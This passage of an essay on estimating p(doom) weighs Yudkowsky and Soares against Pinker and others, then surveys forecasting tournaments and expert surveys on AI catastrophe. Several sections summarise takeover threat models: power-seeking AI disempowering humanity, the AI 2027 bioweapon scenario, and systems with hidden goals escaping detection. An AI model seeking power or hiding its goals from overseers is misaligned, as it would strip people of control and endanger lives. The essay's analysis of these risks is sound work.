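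A reviewer for Lawfare objects that the thesis "remains unproven" because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. To be nearly certain of disaster, a person has to be nearly certain that all three questions have bad answers.

The chess example doesn't justify near-certainty either. We are sure the beginner will lose because chess programs have beaten people in a vast number of games, all with the same rules and the same pieces on each side. Nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with humanity. If one appeared, people would start with nearly all the factories, power stations and armies, and it isn't obvious how much intelligence it would take to overcome that advantage. It might take less than we would like to think, but that possibility isn't enough to justify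 99% confidence that the superintelligence would win.

### The case for confident dismissal

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on the dangers of AI. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He stood by his claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous". His first example was an AI that is told to make paperclips and uses our bodies as raw material.

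In one argument, which Alexander quotes in his reply, Pinker denies that intelligence is a quantity that can keep rising from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that he also thinks the paperclip scenario confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate (*哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*).

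In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he also argues that the scenarios require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. He says they also require an AI clever enough to take over the world but too stupid to see what people meant by their instructions. On Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, though, the AI would understand what people meant but want something else.

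Alexander answers the argument about intelligence by appealing to common sense. He says GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, even if philosophers dispute what the word means. He cites a 2017 joke paper that purports to prove machines can never be bigger than people, because size has many dimensions and a snake, for example, is long but low. A cruise ship is nonetheless bigger than a person, so having many dimensions doesn't rule out such comparisons. He also cites research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to programming. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument that this will happen just before AI reaches the human level.

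This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks AI can't surpass people, but it leaves much of Pinker's case unanswered. Better scores on every test don't show that a system will seek power, or how quickly it could get the knowledge it needed to take over. A brilliant chemist still has to run the reaction and wait for the result. A superintelligence might need far fewer experiments than we do, or run thousands at once, but nobody has shown that it could skip them. If it can't, a takeover might be slow enough for people to notice. That is a good reason to think disaster is less likely, but it hardly justifies putting the probability at one in a million.

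Pinker returned to the subject in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which opens with a passage from "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander helped to write. In it, an AI secretly infects most of humanity with a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker doesn't find this credible. A story with so many details is very improbable, but, as with Cowen's scenarios, that doesn't make extinction itself improbable. Alexander puts the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three, so he isn't at the opposite extreme from Pinker.

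The computer scientist and entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan told Yascha Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that he couldn't categorically rule out human extinction from AI, but he would put it "right up there with aliens might land tomorrow". He called it a made-up risk that comes mainly from science fiction.

That comparison implies an extremely low credence, and we have much better evidence about aliens than about AI. Recorded history covers more than 1.8 million days, and as far as anyone knows, aliens landed on none of them. That alone supports putting the chance of a landing tomorrow below one in a million. There is no similar count for the arrival of superintelligence. Its link with science fiction adds little support for such a low credence, because fiction has also anticipated things that people later built, such as the atomic bombs H. G. Wells wrote about in 1914.

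### The claim with and without its "if"

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states a conditional claim. It doesn't tell us how likely it is that anyone will build superintelligence, and p(doom) depends on that too. Leaving aside other ways in which AI might kill everyone, we can multiply the two:

chance of disaster = chance that someone builds it × chance of disaster if someone does

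Suppose a reader finishes the book 98% confident in its thesis. If she thinks there is an even chance that someone will build superintelligence this century with anything like present methods, her p(doom) is 49%. If she thinks governments will probably prevent this, and puts the chance of it being built at only 10%, her p(doom) is just under 10%. In the second case, she still agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what superintelligence would do, but her p(doom) is close to Evan Hubinger's estimate for the next decade.

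Yudkowsky has also made the unconditional claim. In *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a 2025 New York Times article, a reporter recalls that at their first meeting Yudkowsky told him AI had a 99.5% chance of killing him. To justify that figure, Yudkowsky would need to be at least 99.5% sure that someone will build a deadly AI in the reporter's lifetime, even if he had no doubt about what it would do. This requires a forecast about politics, the chip industry and the pace of research, as well as a theory of AI. He can, without contradicting himself, campaign to stop AI while expecting to fail, but he can't support that expectation with arguments about AI's alien preferences.

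People who confidently dismiss the risk may also do so for either of two reasons. They may think superintelligence is unlikely to arrive, or that it is unlikely to kill everyone if it does. Suppose Carla gives superintelligence a 1% chance of arriving this century and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does. Her p(doom) is 0.5%. David gives it a 90% chance of arriving but only a 0.5% chance of killing everyone if it does, so his p(doom) is 0.45%. If Alexander's argument from the GPT models convinced Carla that superintelligence had a 90% chance of arriving, her p(doom) would rise to 45%. The same argument wouldn't change David's, because he already expects superintelligence to arrive. He might change his mind if researchers found that training regularly produced systems with hidden goals.

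It helps to ask someone who thinks AI almost certainly won't kill everyone which part of the claim that it will they reject. Pinker's argument about intelligence is mostly about whether superintelligence will arrive, and his argument about dominance is about what it would do.

### Six steps at 80%

In 2023, Pinker complained that people who fear extinction "lay out a chain of abstract reasoning" and add "one dubious assumption after another" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*). Tyler Cowen, who posted the passage, called it harsh but close to his own view.

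A disaster that requires many steps can be unlikely even if each step is likely. If it requires six steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the disaster has a 26% chance. If each step has a 50% chance, the disaster has a 1.6% chance. To be 95% sure of the disaster, someone would have to be about 99% sure of every step.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this with real care in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he first released in 2021. He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand their own situation well enough to seek power, and outperform the best people at important tasks. He then estimated the chance that, by 2070, each of the following would be true if the earlier ones were:

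| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People become able to build such systems at a bearable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do great damage | 65% |
| They end up permanently disempowering nearly everyone | 40% |
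| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product, about 5%, is Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that humanity permanently loses control over its future, which need not mean that everyone dies. If we take the first two steps as given, it rises to about 10%, so even Carlsmith's conditional estimate was far from Yudkowsky and Soares's.

The table lets a critic see which step she disagrees with, which an overall figure of 5% would not. Changing only the 40% in the third row to 80% would double the total, and changing it to 4% would divide the total by ten.

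Yudkowsky thinks this kind of calculation often misleads people, and has called the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. One reason is that people estimate the later stages without considering what success in the earlier ones would imply, as Nate Silver did in his forecast for Donald Trump. People are also reluctant to give any step a probability above about 90%, however obvious it is, and a list of steps leaves out other routes to the same result.

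The number of steps also matters. Suppose a forecaster answers "80%" whenever a step seems likely but not certain. With three steps, she arrives at 51%. If someone splits each step in two and she still answers 80% every time, she arrives at 26%, and splitting the steps again brings her to 7%, even though the risk hasn't changed. Her answers should have gone up as the steps got smaller, because less has to be true for each smaller step to hold.

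In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares reversed the list by naming things that must go right for humanity to do well. ("AGI" here means AI about as capable as people across the board.) The state of the world must allow somebody to use AI to bring about a good outcome, researchers must solve alignment well enough for good people to do so, and the organisation that has the AI must function well enough internally to use it that way. A failure in any one of these would be enough for ruin.

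If six things must go right and each has an 80% chance, humanity has a 26% chance of doing well and a 74% chance of doing badly. The forecaster who says "80%" to everything can therefore arrive at a 74% chance of disaster from this list, and 26% from a list of six things that must go wrong. She can't believe both, so she has to change some of her answers. Working through both lists would show her the conflict and give her a reason to revisit the steps she answered too quickly. Someone who works through only one may never notice how much her final number depended on which list she used.

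### Survival stories

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne (2025) start from disaster in *AI Survival Stories*. They examine an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must have been false, and the philosophers identify four ways this could happen:

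- A scientific barrier keeps AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- Some extremely powerful systems do aim to destroy us, but people reliably detect them and switch them off.

Disaster requires all four stories to fail. If each has the same chance of failing once the ones above it have failed, we get these results:

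| Chance that each story fails | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 3% | About one in a million |
| 18% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 99% | 96% |

A one-in-a-million credence in disaster looks much harder to justify in this form. Someone who spread her confidence evenly would have to be 97% sure that science will hit a barrier, 97% sure that humanity would ban the research if it didn't, 97% sure that AI would have harmless goals if the ban failed, and 97% sure that people would catch and stop it if its goals were harmful. Near-certainty of disaster looks just as hard to justify. Someone who is 96% sure of disaster must think that each of the four has only a 1% chance of saving us.

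A sceptic about AI danger doesn't have to spread her confidence evenly across the four stories. If she were 99.9999% sure of one, she could ignore the rest. If she expects AI to be an ordinary technology with no goals of its own, she can put nearly all her confidence in the third story. She may still object that listing four ways to avoid disaster implies a danger she doesn't believe in. But somebody who had never thought about AI might see four hopeful stories side by side and give each a 50% chance without having a reason to. The resulting 6% chance that all four fail would have very little justification.

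The stories also affect one another. If governments fail to agree on a ban because each wants to get ahead, their companies may also be too rushed to align AI properly or watch it closely. If this raises the third story's chance of failing from 50% to 70% and the fourth's from 50% to 80%, the overall chance of disaster rises from 6% to 14%.

Long lists cause the same problem when we start from disaster. Disaster still requires every item to come true, but each item is now the failure of a story. If we split two of the four stories in two and give each of the resulting six a 50% chance of failing, the probability of disaster is again 1.6%.

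### The argument might be wrong

Every number so far has taken its own argument for granted. Suppose a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is really the chance of the catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. The report could contain a bad theory, a bad model or a slip in the arithmetic. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the probability we want is:

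P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical line means "if". The first half of the formula covers the case where the argument is sound, and the second half covers the case where it isn't.

Ord and his colleagues suppose that the report looks very solid, so they give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, they put the chance of a catastrophe at only 1 in 1,000. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the report is flawed and a catastrophe happens. That is about a thousand times the report's own figure for the chance of catastrophe, so nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

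The chance of a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Many other papers have serious flaws that aren't bad enough for retraction. As evidence of how often people get simple arithmetic wrong, they also cite hospital staff, who make mistakes in roughly 1 to 2% of drug doses even though lives depend on them.

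We can apply this to AI at both extremes. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that puts extinction at one in a million. She gives the argument a 1% chance of being wrong, and extinction a 5% chance if it is:

(0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.05 × 0.01) = about 0.0005

Her credence in extinction should be about one in 2,000, which is 500 times the one in a million her argument gave her. If she thinks the chance of extinction would be only 0.1% even if her argument failed, her credence should still be about one in 90,000. If she accepts 5% for that chance, she can keep a credence near one in a million only if the chance of a flaw in her argument is well below one in 50,000.

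Now suppose someone has an argument that makes disaster 99% likely. He gives it a 20% chance of being wrong, and disaster a 10% chance if it is:

(0.99 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.812

His credence should be about 81%. That is still very high, and he would be right to be frightened, but it leaves a 19% chance of survival, compared with 1% under his argument. Even if his argument made disaster certain, he could reach Yudkowsky's 99.5% only if the chance of a flaw in it were below 0.6%.

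Credences in the middle move much less when we allow for the argument being wrong. If an argument gives 10% and has a 1% chance of being wrong, the overall probability must lie between 9.9% and 10.9%, however likely the outcome is if the argument is wrong. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post discussing Ord's later work, adds that a fairly high estimate can't be a hundred times too low, but it can easily be a hundred times too high. A p(doom) of 10% could therefore be far too high, but it can be at most ten times too low.

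Yudkowsky and Pinker have both misjudged something related to AI, so their current arguments about it could also be flawed. *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Shariatmadari, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't foresee how recklessly companies would release them, according to IT之家. Shariatmadari rightly says that a serial doom-monger can still be right, and so can someone who has underestimated AI before. But neither man's record justifies putting the chance of a mistake in his next argument below 1%.

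It is sometimes reasonable to dismiss a fear with near certainty, even when nobody has run the experiment before. When physicists were about to switch on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the earth. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10<sup>-40</sup>, as *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts. But nobody can be that sure that an argument has no mistake. If there is a one in a billion chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a billion chance of disaster if it is, the probability of disaster is already 10<sup>-18</sup>, far higher than Mangano's figure. Ord and colleagues concluded in the published version of their paper that the risks were larger than the official estimates.

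But physicists also had an argument that didn't depend on the details of particle theory. Cosmic rays, some with more energy than the collider's beams, have been striking the earth and other bodies for billions of years, and the earth and the stars are still here. Ord and colleagues explain that a second, independent argument reduces the chance of error. If the AI sceptic in the example had two independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both were wrong would be 1 in 10,000, and her credence would fall from one in 2,000 to about 6 in a million.

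Arguments for dismissing the danger of AI are rarely independent in this way. Many depend on AI remaining a tool that does what people ask. If it doesn't, those arguments fail together, so having five of them is hardly better than having one. Similarly, many routes to extinction depend on AI having stable goals of its own and conflicting with people over resources.

### Who has to prove it?

People often try to settle the matter by putting the burden of proof on the other side. Sceptics say that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that nobody has to prove the world won't end. People who fear AI say that anyone who wants to build something more intelligent than humanity should have to show it is safe.

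In a criminal trial, the burden of proof requires jurors to acquit when the evidence is inconclusive, but they don't have to believe that the defendant is innocent. A juror who thinks he is 70% likely to be guilty should vote to acquit, and she can still act on that estimate outside court. Similarly, a law requiring AI companies to prove that their systems are safe before selling them wouldn't be evidence that the systems are dangerous.

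*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers had argued against the launch the night before. They later testified that managers seemed to want them to prove that the launch was unsafe, when they were used to having to prove that it was safe. They had no large set of trials to draw on and couldn't prove it. The managers could learn nothing from that failure about whether the shuttle would hold together.

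Anyone who states a credence should give some reason for it, whether it is high or low, and even if they treat it as the default.

Many sceptics start from the assumption that predicted catastrophes don't happen. Shariatmadari mentions Malthus, who expected population growth to bring famine, and the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Yudkowsky and Soares list dangers that people played down, such as leaded petrol and Chernobyl. Each list contains only cases that support its side. Programmers spent years fixing computers before 2000, so that case may show that warnings work. To defend the starting assumption, a sceptic would have to explain why AI belongs with the false alarms, which leads back to the reference class problem.

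AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes the book's default expectation that people will lose control of any superhuman AI they build. One defence of this is that only a tiny fraction of the goals an AI could have would leave room for humans. But developers are aiming for good goals, so how accurately training picks them out matters more than how many bad ones are possible. Similarly, an archer's chance of hitting a bullseye depends more on her skill than on how much of the wall lies outside it. Yudkowsky and Soares think training is hopelessly inaccurate, and their argument depends on their evidence for that.

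Alexander's "default hypothesis" is that each generation of GPT will be better than the last. It has more direct evidence than either of the other defaults, because people can compare the models. But as he admits, it doesn't predict when progress will slow down. It is also only about what AI will be able to do, so we can't infer from it what AI will do to people.

The sceptics' arguments have also been tested less in one respect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that newspapers sometimes cover criticism of the idea that AI poses an existential risk at length, while academics have given it much less attention. Arguments that few people have tried to refute are more likely to contain undiscovered flaws, so a confident sceptic should raise her estimate of the chance that she is wrong, although the lack of scrutiny doesn't show that she is.

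If someone starts at 95% because of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument and then finds a fatal flaw in it, she should return to whatever the rest of her evidence supports, which was 10% in the example above, rather than drop to zero. The same goes for a reader who dismissed the danger because he thought machines could never be more intelligent than people. If he changes his mind about that, he has lost his reason for a credence of one in a million, but he still has no reason to adopt 95%.

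## What do experts and others predict, and how have their forecasts fared?

Someone who gives up an extreme credence can look to other people's estimates for a replacement. Researchers have collected these estimates from hundreds of people at a time, and can now compare some of those people's shorter-range forecasts with what happened.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of its 169 participants were experts on AI or other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. The tournament had four stages of forecasting and discussion, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. Participants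 were paid for persuading others as well as for forecasting well.

Asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100, the median AI expert said 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. So the AI experts' upper and lower quartiles differed by a factor of 48, much more than the factor of 8 between the two groups' medians.

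The tournament also produced figures that are easy to confuse with these. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median domain expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. The same groups put the chance of a catastrophe, which need not kill everyone, at 20% and 9%. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) simplify the results in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the tournament's forecasters estimated roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI. That was the AI experts' median, about eight times the superforecasters'.

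Few participants changed their minds after months of argument, even among the most active. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that hardly any evidence exists that could change people's minds, so participants end with roughly the priors they started with. That may be right, but people also defend positions in an argument that they would later abandon in private. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's later study of why such disagreements last.

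Participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates of the risks from biological and nuclear weapons, according to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute. Perhaps some people are just more pessimistic than others, and their p(doom) partly reflects that pessimism. But the estimates might also be correlated for a good reason, since someone who expects very capable AI may expect it to help people make biological weapons.

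### How to grade a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as she predicts, so that about 20% of the events she gives a 20% chance happen. But she can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, she could forecast a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell on which days rain is more likely.

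A scoring rule measures both a forecaster's calibration and her ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The *Brier score* is the square of the difference between her probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened, so it is 0 if she was certain and right, and falls towards minus infinity as that probability approaches zero.

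Under both rules, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she thinks an event has a 20% chance and says so, her expected Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.16. If she says 10% or 30%, it worsens to 0.17.

One of the tournament's questions was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% probability, and domain experts had given it 8.6%. If we grade these forecasts as answers to a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.95 and a natural-log score of −3.77, and the experts get 0.84 and −2.45.

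The difference between two forecasts' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. The experts gave the gold medal a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so the medal favours the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of about 3.7.

### What happened to 38 of the forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, including the one about the olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results.

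Both groups underestimated AI. Language models also scored much higher than most participants expected on three standard tests. These are the probabilities that each group gave to the results that AI systems achieved:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives a combined ratio of about 65 in the experts' favor. This greatly overstates the evidence, because the four results aren't independent. All four followed from AI improving faster than people expected, so someone who misjudged the general pace was likely to miss all of them.

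Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million. The experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate.

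Over all 38 questions in the tournament, domain experts and trained forecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 claim that domain experts do worse than trained forecasters did not hold in this tournament.

Members of the public did far worse. The institute asked a sample of educated people the same questions, and they scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is about the difference between an average participant and one at the third percentile.

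Yet individual experts and superforecasters did no better than two simple methods, predicting that nothing will change and predicting that the present trend will continue. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Neither method is much help with extinction. Predicting no change would be right every year until humans went extinct, and there is no trend in human extinctions to extend.

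Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, because some people guess too high and others too low, and part of the error cancels. The median forecast was probably a little better than predicting no change, but not better than extending the trend. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that combining forecasts helps with extinction, because most forecasters might share the same bias. The questions about AI support their worry, since nearly everyone erred in the same direction and a median can't correct that.

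### Were the worried people more accurate?

The institute found that the correlations between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A difference in accuracy between people with a high p(doom) and people with a low one would have given us some reason to prefer the more accurate group's view of the long run.

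Short-range skill may still be relevant. Only some of the questions were about AI, and participants' accuracy differed partly because of luck, so 38 answers might not reveal a modest link. The next large batch of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

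A survey of forecasts for 2025 alone had a similar result. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, questioned 421 people, and Epoch AI analysed their answers. Most respondents had some experience in AI, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than people at every job would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Their median forecasts of AI test scores were mostly accurate. They expected the best score on a set of very hard mathematics problems to rise from 2% to 40%, and it rose to 40.7%. But they expected the best score on a set of cybersecurity tasks to reach 62%, and it reached 82%.

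The same respondents did worse at predicting AI's effects on the world. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Extinction would be an effect on the world, so accurate forecasts of test scores are weak evidence that someone can predict it.

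People who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. This is possible because two people can predict the same test scores for next year, yet one may think that a system with those scores could soon do most jobs, and the other that it would still be decades away from doing so.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes AI as an anomaly because leading forecasters underestimate its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, which the post counts as another failure. (These are famous unsolved problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize.) The usual method of starting from past frequencies and adjusting a little may work badly for AI. Or forecasters may have been repeating a single mistake since 2022, and they could overestimate progress next.

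Underestimating how capable AI will be is different from underestimating how dangerous it will be. A superforecaster who gave extinction a 0.4% chance mainly because he didn't expect very capable AI this century has a reason to raise that figure, given his record. If he instead expected very capable AI but thought people would control it, the olympiad result does little to weaken his reasons.

### Estimates since the tournament

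The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Narayanan advises it despite his criticism of extinction forecasts, as the preface to *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* mentions.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant, while in the rapid-progress scenario, AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

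| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 2% and 10% in the last row each apply to one scenario, slow or rapid progress, so neither is the experts' overall estimate. An overall estimate also depends on how likely each scenario is. Someone who gave rapid progress a 30% chance and slow progress 70% would get 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%.

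LEAP does ask about the scenarios, but a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* doubts that the answers are probabilities. Panel members predict what percentage of the panel will choose each scenario in December 2030 as the one that best fits what happened. A member who is sure that progress will be slow, but expects 30% of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 30% for rapid progress even though she gives it no chance. Putting her 30% into the calculation above would give a probability that she doesn't hold.

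The figures also don't show that rapid progress itself makes a catastrophe five times as likely, because worlds with rapid progress may differ in other ways, such as having weaker regulation. Still, forecasters on both sides said speed explains part of the difference in risk, since it leaves society less time to adapt.

LEAP participants also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median member of the public gave it 35%, well below the median expert's 62% and the median superforecaster's 70%.

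The superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts on this question, though in 2022 they had been much less worried than AI experts about extinction. These views are compatible, because someone can think that AI will probably kill 50 people but almost certainly won't kill everyone.

Late in 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The 272 experts estimated that, if organisations and governments took no new precautions, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. They put the chance at 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

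The Delphi study set a much lower threshold for catastrophe than LEAP did, so its far higher numbers aren't directly comparable with LEAP's 0.08% to 1% by 2030. It counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion or the collapse of democracy worldwide. LEAP's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people.

Even so, the two studies are hard to reconcile. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that their smaller disaster, any AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, will happen by 2050. They also gave about a one-in-four chance that, if it happens, it will be by 2031. Together these suggest a probability of roughly 15% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability to a single kind of risk, and mostly for greater harm. Part of the difference may be that Saeri and colleagues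 reported averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP reports medians.

The choice between reporting a median and an average can matter a lot, as a survey by the research group AI Impacts shows. In 2023 it asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%. At least half of them answered 5% or less, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the average. The question had no deadline, and it also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

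The 2026 paper reports that an audience at a public Harvard event was asked nearly the same question and gave an average answer of 50.5% before the event began. This version added the condition that AI development was "unimpeded", and people who attend an event about AI risk are unlikely to be typical. The paper also notes that AI had advanced a great deal in the meantime.

Wording alone can change forecasts by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an even chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047. They gave an even chance that every occupation would be fully automatable only by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, though it is hard to see which occupation would be left if machines could do every task better than people. The forecast for all tasks had also changed quickly, from 2060 in a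 similar survey a year earlier.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who choose to work on AI probably already believe it will transform the world, so they may overestimate its dangers. They mention that critics of the AI Impacts survey also worry about who chose to reply. Its organisers found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, which makes a skewed sample less likely, but the more worried people within each group may still have been keener to answer. Researchers' belief in their field could also lead them to underestimate the dangers. In the same survey, 68% thought good outcomes from such machines were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of this group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

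The newest forecasters are AI systems. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock, uses them to estimate the risk of disasters of varying severity, up to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. Harford reports that their estimates of the chance of AI killing about a billion people were under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Their estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 8.5% by 2050.

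AI systems have become good at forecasting ordinary questions. On 5 September 2026, they took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found their accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of skilled human forecasters on its own set of questions. A forecaster who works with a company that builds such systems warns in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the contests are more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

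So far, that success gives us little reason to trust AI forecasts of extinction. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress just as people have, and nobody has found a good way to test them on questions decades away. They also learn from what people write, including published estimates, so if their figures resemble LEAP's, we shouldn't count them as an independent opinion.

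The main estimates look less contradictory once we put the events and deadlines beside them:

| Who | Event | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar permanent disempowerment | No deadline | 5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% (slow) or 10% (rapid) |
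| AI forecasters, 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | Under 5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |

Extinction would also kill over 10% of people, so a consistent forecaster can't think it more likely than the death of over 10% of people. An expert could therefore have said 3% in 2022 and 10% for the rapid scenario in 2026 without becoming more worried.

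### Could a record expose someone who exaggerates rare dangers?

Superforecasters and AI experts disagree about the probability of an event that both consider unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we could not use past forecasts to decide which of two forecasters to trust about such an event, because exaggerating rare dangers barely worsens a forecaster's record.

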